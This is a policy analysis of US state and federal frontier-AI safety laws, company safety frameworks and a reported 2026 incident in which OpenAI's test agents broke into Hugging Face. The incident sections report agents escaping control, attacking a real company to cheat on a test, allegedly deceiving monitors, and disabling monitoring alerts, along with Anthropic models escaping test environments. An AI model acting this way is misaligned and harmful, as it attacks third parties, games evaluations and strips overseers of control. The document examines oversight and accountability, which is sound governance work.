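OpenAI's one firm rule is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it takes further measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. But the company also decides how much risk is acceptable and uses "holistic judgment" to decide which tier the model has reached. A prosecutor could win if OpenAI skipped the assessment or ignored its result, but winning would be far harder if the company had assessed the risk honestly and got it wrong.

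OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This record could be very important in an investigation because it would show what the company believed before anything went wrong.

OpenAI's vague language is consistent with the worry that binding frameworks encourage vague promises. The company may have chosen it because of the February accusation, but the document also had to serve as a public summary of the fuller framework OpenAI maintains under the EU's code, and summaries are usually less specific.

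SB 53 probably still applies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in some ways. OpenAI could violate the law's ban on misleading statements by describing a safeguard there that it knew didn't exist. It is less clear whether California could punish the company merely for departing from the framework, now that OpenAI has named another document as the one that counts under the law.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

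Anthropic made the same division before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote that policy and dropped a pledge to pause.

Zhu quotes the old and new wording. Under the old policy, Anthropic compared each model during training with existing models that required a higher standard of security. If the new model was at least as capable, the company would pause training until it had that security in place. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similarly capable model. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes its lead is significant.

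Anthropic said it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the whole industry would have to deal with some risks together. This reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. But a promise to pause is most useful when companies are competing closely, and a promise that lapses when a rival catches up gives the public little protection at that point.

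Anthropic had already weakened the pledge once. In 2023 it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk, and allowed its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to approve quicker substitute measures. Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account of the revision. Anthropic did explain the loss of its unilateral commitments at length in 2026, but it left out 27 of the 86 material changes in that year's revision. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

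SB 53 didn't prevent any of this, because Anthropic had designated a different document as its legal framework. Including the pledge in that document would have made little difference. The company would only have had to publish the new text and its reasons for the change, and it did both at once voluntarily.

Six days later, on 2 March, Anthropic revised the compliance framework's risk tiers in all four categories it covers. In June and July, Anthropic changed some of the framework's thresholds and terms to match newer versions of its voluntary policy. So the voluntary policy, which Anthropic may change as it likes, is shaping the standard that California can enforce. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions of the compliance framework from its website, so outsiders can read a short description of each change but can't check whether the tiers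 became stricter or looser.

This does not show that Anthropic became less careful. Its later delay in pretraining a model, which no law required, suggests that it did not. A company can behave better than its written policy requires, but it can also rewrite a strict policy as soon as following it becomes expensive.

### What a self-written standard lets a state enforce

Meta's revision shows that a state can lose a safety commitment when a company changes its own rules. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised that if its tests showed a "high" risk, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Since April 2026, the framework has allowed Meta to release a high-risk model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

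Under the old rule, a prosecutor would have needed to show little more than the test result and the release, but under the new one they would have to persuade a court that Meta's engineers were wrong about the safeguards. The old rule may have been less strict than it sounds, since it also required staff to reduce the risk to moderate, and it makes sense to allow the release of a model whose safeguards work. But Meta replaced an easily enforced promise with one that is hard to enforce. It did so openly, so a law about openness would not prohibit the change.

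The legislature knew that it was leaving companies to set the standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill required developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. The state can therefore require a company to have a framework, follow the current version, and publish its reasons for changing it. These requirements help an employee who objects when a manager wants to skip a promised test, because the manager would now be proposing to break the law.

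Zhu suggests making companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already comes close when it publishes a marked-up copy of a revised policy. In the one such revision Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but readers could not properly identify two of them from the written summaries. New York's new office might be able to require such a list by regulation, if a court agreed that this only implemented the act.

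A list would make weakened commitments easier to notice, but it wouldn't prevent them. A legislature could go a little further by keeping the original commitment binding for, say, 60 days after a company announces a weaker one. The company then couldn't weaken a commitment and immediately release a model that the original would have barred. This would still be a modest law, since no official could reject the new version.

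### What the regulators have done

California's Office of Emergency Services has opened an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large developers also use it to file summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, either quarterly or on another "reasonable schedule" that they give the office in writing.

Cal OES's page for the law does not give the number of reports. If Brookings was right that there are five to eight large developers, and all of them file quarterly, the state would receive 20 to 32 of these internal-use summaries in the first year. Starting in 2027, annual summaries of critical safety incidents will combine and anonymise the reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). With so few companies, anyone who follows the news could match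 a detailed description to its developer, so the agency may have to choose between protecting companies' identities and giving legislators useful information.

The number of incidents will also be hard to interpret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules that found several gaps in how they handle incidents, including no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related events that are each too small to count. If the first summary lists two incidents, legislators won't know whether companies also had 200 near misses.

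Near misses occurred repeatedly in 2026. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute isn't a developer and has no duty to report them to California. A developer that saw similar behaviour in its own tests might also have no duty to report it, if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived the company in the way the statute describes.

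Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their guide to implementing SB 53 in November 2026, ten months after the law took effect. They still treated some basic questions as California's to decide, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. That is a slow start for a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence quickly. But the agency can still ask for more detail before companies and officials settle into a routine.

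European regulators can see more because the EU's code of practice requires companies to send the Commission's AI Office each update to their safety frameworks within five business days, with a list of what changed and why. Zhu points out that the office already has what it needs to work out how much each signatory leaves unannounced. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce its powers over models with fines.

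Whether it will use those powers is less certain. Schwab and colleagues discuss the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argues that Europe has repeatedly delayed implementing its AI Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers would be politically fragile. They also describe a debate over whether the EU's rules affect anyone outside Europe. One side expects companies to sell the same model everywhere and merely give European customers better paperwork. The other notes that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the European version should become the global one.

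OpenAI uses one public document for both California and the EU, which is mild evidence that the paperwork, at least, is converging. It would be easier to tell whether the models are changing too if the AI Office ordered a company to add a safeguard and outside testers then checked whether American customers also got it.

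## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of the California law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised cyberattacks by a model and a model's escape from its developer's control. Yet the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under two laws that are not specific to AI.

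### From disclosure to lawsuit

The main events after the break-in were these:

- 21 July: OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
- 22 August: OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The date comes from Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026).
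- 26 August: OpenAI published a report acknowledging that its agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).
- By 6 September: Bonta had opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story.
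- 30 September: Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office announced the next day in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).
- 16 November: Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

The state did not need a report under SB 53 to find out about the break-in. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". If OpenAI had discovered the break-in on the day of the announcement, the law's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August.

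The state could have learned much more about OpenAI's other incidents under a broader reporting duty. According to Xinhua's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", but OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Some may have been minor.

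### Why the break-in did not count

The table compares the break-in with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 lists. The comparison is an inference from the statute's wording, and the state may have reasoned differently.

| What SB 53 requires developers to report | What fits | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, causing death or injury | Agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems | Injury, and probably the theft or tampering |
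| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass | A cyberattack that no human directed | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents got around OpenAI's controls | Deception, and the higher catastrophic risk |

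Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The break-in is very unlikely to have caused $1 billion in property damage. The state also couldn't reach that amount by adding up the damage from OpenAI's 80 or more incidents, because the law counts each incident's damage separately.

The injury requirement is harder to defend for loss of control. Agents that attack computers rarely injure anyone unless they reach something like a hospital or a power grid. A company could therefore repeatedly lose control of agents that break into other businesses and never have to report it under this category.

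The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, so it is the closest to a warning system. It can cover behaviour during an evaluation, because SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to provoke the behaviour in question, which here means deceiving the developer to escape its controls. The exclusion would apply if OpenAI had given a model an opportunity to switch off its monitoring to see whether it would. Instead, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they attacked a real company to cheat on the test. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test naturally provokes hacking, but that argument seems weak.

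Deception is a bigger obstacle, because an agent that exploits a software flaw has not necessarily deceived its developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". But he also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If those signs were obvious, the escape looks less like deception.

Even if the agents were deceptive, the state would also have to show that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own statements would help, since it called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An agent that breaks into a company to cheat on a test might break into something more important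 for an equally trivial reason. But OpenAI could reply that copying test answers is very different from killing 50 people, and SB 53 gives no way to measure how much one raises the risk of the other.

A later discovery fits the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The exclusion for evaluations would be less likely to apply to agents in internal use, but the state would still need to show deception and a higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

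The law did require some preparation for this kind of event. Diario TI notes that large developers must already assess the risk of a model evading oversight while they use it internally, so the summaries OpenAI sends to California may have discussed this risk. But an investigator would find a summary of possible problems much less useful than a list of 80 problems that occurred.

### Bonta's case against OpenAI

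In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew could carry out cyberattacks, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

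The complaint makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. He also objects to OpenAI's agents accessing other people's systems without authorisation.

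The other claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. A typical case might be a factory that pollutes a town's air. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on the internet, and that this danger outweighs the testing's value to society.

The title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute as grounds for the suit, not SB 53. SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because a company that breaks its published framework violates SB 53, and a violation of another law can count as an unlawful business practice.

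There are good reasons to put the general laws first. SB 53 offers only a fine. But Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's ban on misleading statements also might not cover a false assurance about ordinary network security.

The fines alone would be small unless the court counted a great many violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by OpenAI Foundation and one by OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted violations by the number of customers who had received a misleading assurance, and there were 10,000 of them, the total would be $50 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI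 to return any money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

Bonta may have another source of leverage. Shopifreaks reports that he was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and that the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments. One commitment was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. Such an agreement can be stricter than SB 53 because the state helps write it, but it binds only one company.

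OpenAI says in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that all the large AI developers have found. It has some grounds, since Anthropic's models also broke out of test environments and into three outside organisations. But OpenAI can't defend itself by pointing to another company's break-ins, which are more useful as an argument for a rule that covers both companies.

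OpenAI and the state also disagree about whether the company has cooperated. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports this allegation. OpenAI denies stonewalling, and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the state disputes this claim about severity, citing an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

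Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow, who has covered many cases against secretive technology companies, agreed that litigation can expose how they work, but only if the companies don't settle first. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

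### The same event under other laws

According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. Newsom had promoted SB 53 as cutting-edge, but his later support for letting the state order emergency shutdowns suggests that he also sees a gap. Comparing the laws shows what Wiener's original bill would have added. Apart from the state's conclusion about SB 53, the answers about reporting are inferences and assume each law was fully in force in July 2026.

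| Law | Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? | Could officials have sought an order under this law? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | No |
| SB 1047 | Probably, within 72 hours | Yes, from a court |
| RAISE as passed | Probably, within 72 hours | Yes, from a court |
| RAISE as amended | Probably not | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, without undue delay | Yes, from the Commission, for a model on the European market |

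SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have required a developer to report a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a much larger disaster. OpenAI might have denied that the attack increased this risk, but its description of the attack as a warning shot would have made a denial awkward.

It is less clear that either bill would have prevented the attack. Their bans on dangerous releases made exceptions for evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating these models. SB 1047 would also have required OpenAI to be able to shut a model down completely, but if the company learned of the attack from its victim, it would have done so days too late. SB 1047's safety protocol was more relevant because it might have forced OpenAI to monitor its tests better. How much better would have depended on what the company wrote in the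 protocol and how strictly the state enforced it.

New York's amended act keeps a deception category like California's and otherwise requires injury or catastrophe, so it probably would not have covered the break-in either. The legislature had passed a definition that probably would have covered it, but replaced that definition four months before the break-in. New York's new office might still be able to close this gap by regulation.

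Illinois uses California's definitions, so OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report there either. But an independent auditor would have checked whether OpenAI was following its framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. If those policies were part of the framework, an auditor could discover that kind of violation, though perhaps months after the attack.

The EU's rules are the hardest to apply. Their definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so access to customer datasets might qualify if those datasets contained personal information. OpenAI would also have had a direct duty to reduce systemic risks. But one of the two models in the test was an unreleased prototype, and it is unclear how far the rules apply to a model that nobody in Europe can use. The Commission would have had a stronger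 case over the other model, which was already public.

### How much the episode counts against SB 53

SB 53's defenders can say that the legislature wrote it for mass-casualty disasters and that the break-in, which killed nobody, wasn't one. A law that required a report every time an agent misbehaved in a test could also overwhelm officials with trivial cases. If eight companies each had 80 incidents, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive 640 reports.

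This is a good reason not to fine OpenAI $1 million for each incident, but a weak reason not to tell the state about them. SB 53's supporters defended it largely as a way to collect evidence for later laws. The break-in produced some of the best evidence yet about loss of control, but the law's incident reporting rules didn't require OpenAI to submit it. If the state hired a few people, they could sort through 640 short reports in a year.

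Earlier drafts of the bill had set a lower threshold than the final law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law. The break-in therefore supports the criticism that legislators gave up something useful, though an earlier draft might not have covered every detail of this case.

Bonta's lawsuit shows that a state with a modest AI law can still act under its general laws. He might use them to win the court-ordered safeguards that SB 53 doesn't provide. An opponent of SB 53 could go further and argue that California never needed a special law, since existing laws can deal with the harm.

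But Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack, and the case could take years. He can also choose not to sue the next company. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general more worried about the budget might have accepted OpenAI's promises to improve.

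The general laws are also vague. A judge in the nuisance case may have to weigh the danger of OpenAI's testing against its value to society. That standard is no more precise than the "unreasonable risk" standard that critics disliked in the original RAISE Act. Companies would learn what the law required only after an accident and a long trial. A statute requiring every developer to isolate and monitor dangerous tests would be clearer and would address OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

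OpenAI has proposed part of such a statute. It wants SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget. This closely matches what its agents did to Hugging Face, and the requirement would apply even if no one was injured. OpenAI hopes compatible state laws will become the basis for a federal standard, Diario TI reports, so the proposal also serves its interest in uniform rules.

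The simplest change to the reporting rules would be to delete the words about death and injury from the loss-of-control category. If that produced too many trivial reports, the legislature could limit the category to cases in which a model enters someone else's systems without permission. California would also need the monitoring duty, because a company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI missed the signs that its agents had escaped, neither change to the reporting rules would have helped in the weeks before the attack.

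## Whether the first laws have led to stronger ones

By December 2026, fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, no state had followed it with a law that lets officials stop a frontier model. But Illinois and California had added rules on auditing, and a bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. The bill's original version would also void the three state laws.

### What the states did next

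| Step | Stronger or weaker than what came before | Link to an earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| California passes SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047, September 2025 | Weaker: no release ban, shutdown duty or audits | Same sponsor, who reused parts of SB 1047 |
| Utah considers HB 286, early 2026 | Close to SB 53, plus child-protection plans; failed | Same thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline as SB 53 |
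| New York amends the RAISE Act, March 2026 | Weaker: no release ban | Copies most of SB 53 |
| Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act, May 2026 | Weaker: fewer safety and testing duties | Rewrites its own law |
| Illinois enacts SB 315, July 2026 | Stronger: yearly audits | Uses SB 53's definitions |
| California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Stronger: more outside auditing | Legislators introduced both before SB 53 passed |

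The three weaker laws came first and the two stronger ones last, which seems to support the view that the early laws were a useful first step. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but SB 1047 was vetoed, so the difference between them is not evidence of how a first law affects later ones. SB 53's first clear effect on another state was in New York, where Hochul used its wording to replace a stricter bill.

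Illinois is the best evidence that the early laws were a useful first step. Its legislators kept California's definitions unchanged and added audits. CSIS notes that the initial version of New York's RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, and that California's legislators added this requirement to SB 53 in July 2025. Both states then dropped it amid industry opposition. A Michigan bill includes the requirement but is not close to passing, and CSIS thinks it could be dropped there too. Massachusetts is considering a bill that leaves audits optional, as SB 53 does.

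When Newsom called for national regulation, he signed California's two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which returned the state to auditing a year after it had dropped the subject. Legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law, so SB 53 did not inspire them, though it may have made them easier to pass. The power to order emergency shutdowns was still only a proposal from Newsom's expert panel.

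In Utah, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. It does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican primary voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote.

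A first law can also be weakened, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 act dealt mainly with AI systems that help to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled or the original had taken effect. The new version relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a complaint from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The original burdened far more companies than SB 53 does, so it had more opponents, but its replacement still shows that a first law may not stay in place long enough for legislators to build on it.

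### An executive order and a three-year bar

When Salib wrote his defence of RAISE, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

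An executive order can discourage states from passing laws, but it cannot repeal the ones they have. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, made this objection within days. Some supporters of a single national standard also think the president needs Congress. Jung (2026), of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise.

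The administration's pressure seems to have worked best on states that were already hesitating. Utah's Senate let HB 286 die, and Colorado rewrote its act while the Justice Department was suing. Illinois and California passed their audit laws anyway. Connecticut also went ahead with a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked the governor to veto it.

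On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire government-licensed auditors. In return, Section 121 would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

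The draft was meant to restrain the states, but it also borrowed from them. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the draft built on the audit requirement that distinguished Illinois' bill, and that its release so soon after the Illinois legislature passed that bill was "probably not a coincidence".

A range of critics objected to the three-year bar. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states warned in a letter that the industry would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it "net-negative as written".

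Bullock's two judgements are consistent because the draft's benefits would arrive slowly, while its drawbacks would take effect at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same danger. Congress can void state laws the day it passes a statute, but officials need years to develop ways of testing models and build up a supply of qualified assessors. In the meantime, companies might have neither state nor federal rules to follow.

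### What the FRONTIER Act would add

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Four more members joined them as sponsors, making three from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows SB 53 closely. It uses the same computing threshold and the same casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk. It also has the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but unlike SB 53, it would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore very probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

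The bill would also fill some of the gaps in the state laws. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a framework that committed it to almost nothing. The heavier duties would begin at $1 billion of AI spending and $50 million of revenue over three years, which would cover a well-funded company that had made few sales.

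Under the federal proposal, the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed assessor. Illinois' auditors check whether a company follows the law and its own procedures, but the federal assessors would judge whether its safeguards were good enough. They would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about that.

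Section 8 makes the bill a stronger law by the definition used here. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
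3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

None of the three states could block the release of the model in the earlier example, which can help make a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the company was large enough to need a licensed assessor and the assessor judged the danger imminent, the assessor would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary, who could stop the release.

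The maximum fine for ignoring an order is $10 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about $178 million a day, so it could afford the fine. But anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison, and a court would have to order compliance once the US attorney general proved the violation.

The Secretary, a political appointee, could also decline to act. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

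### What the FRONTIER Act would take away

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. It has no end date, unlike the June draft's three-year bar. The sponsors' explanation, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law they were targeting.

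A state attorney general might argue that SB 53 would survive preemption because its obligations are not "new". Neither the bill's definitions nor Section 9 explains what "new" means. The sponsors' summary would count against that argument, but such a vague word could lead to years of litigation.

States would keep their general laws, so Bonta could still have sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. States could also continue to regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

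A state might even be able to ban dangerous releases. The three areas include any requirement to get outside approval before release, which would prevent a state from setting up a licensing system. But a plain ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York repealed, does not obviously fall within any of them. New York's attorney general could also ask to receive the federal reports, which might provide evidence for enforcing such a ban. Companies would reply that another part of Section 9 protects state rules on using AI only if those rules impose no duties on developers about release, and a court could side with either the state or the companies.

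The preemption is broader than it first appears. Section 9 protects every AI developer from these state rules, including those whose models are too small for the federal rules to cover. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold for federal coverage but not lower it. If a dangerous model took only 10^25 operations to train in 2029, the federal act would not cover it, and no state could require its developer to disclose the tests or report an accident.

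The timing also leaves the gap the Institute for Security and Technology feared. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal frameworks. California could therefore lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework rules a year before the federal replacement began.

### Anthropic's draft and the company's reply

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

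Both texts require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the government or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

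Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. The draft would also void the three state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

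SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also made officials go to court, so the requirement is not unreasonable in itself. But those bills left other states free to act if the court refused. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI, argued that if Congress preempts state safety laws, "the least you can do" is create federal rules that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could have tightened the federal rules.

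Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He suggests its enforcement is weak because the administration had treated Anthropic capriciously and the company wanted protection. CSIS describes an incident that may help explain this. On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

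Within three days of the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some other complaints.

The episode weakens the case that the early laws are a useful first step. Anthropic had supported all three state laws, then circulated draft federal legislation that would have voided them and blocked stronger ones. This fits the worry that companies will accept modest rules and later ask Congress to make them the limit. However, the draft did more than copy the state laws, and the reaction forced a partial retreat almost at once.

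### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

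The same state laws would fare very differently under the four federal proposals:

| Federal proposal | California's existing disclosure rules | Illinois' audits | A new state release ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Probably barred for three years | Probably barred for three years | Depends on whether releasing a model counts as developing it |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Void, if courts follow the sponsors | Void, if courts follow the sponsors | Might survive |
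| Anthropic's draft, October | Void | Void | Void |
| Trahan's outline, November | Survive where they are stricter | Survive where they are stricter | Should survive |

Under Trahan's outline, later law would build on SB 53, even if the stricter federal rules replaced most of its text. Its definitions would apply nationwide, and California could add to them. The July version would use many of the same definitions but stop states from adding to them in the three areas it covers.

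If federal law sets a floor, someone must decide whether a state's law is stricter, and the answer will not always be obvious. Suppose a state made companies publish their full audit reports but required only one audit a year. Federal assessors would see more and look more often, but the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to their reports. The state's law would be stronger on disclosure but weaker on inspection. Trahan's bill could avoid this problem by requiring laws to be compared provision by provision, or by listing state powers that it would never preempt.

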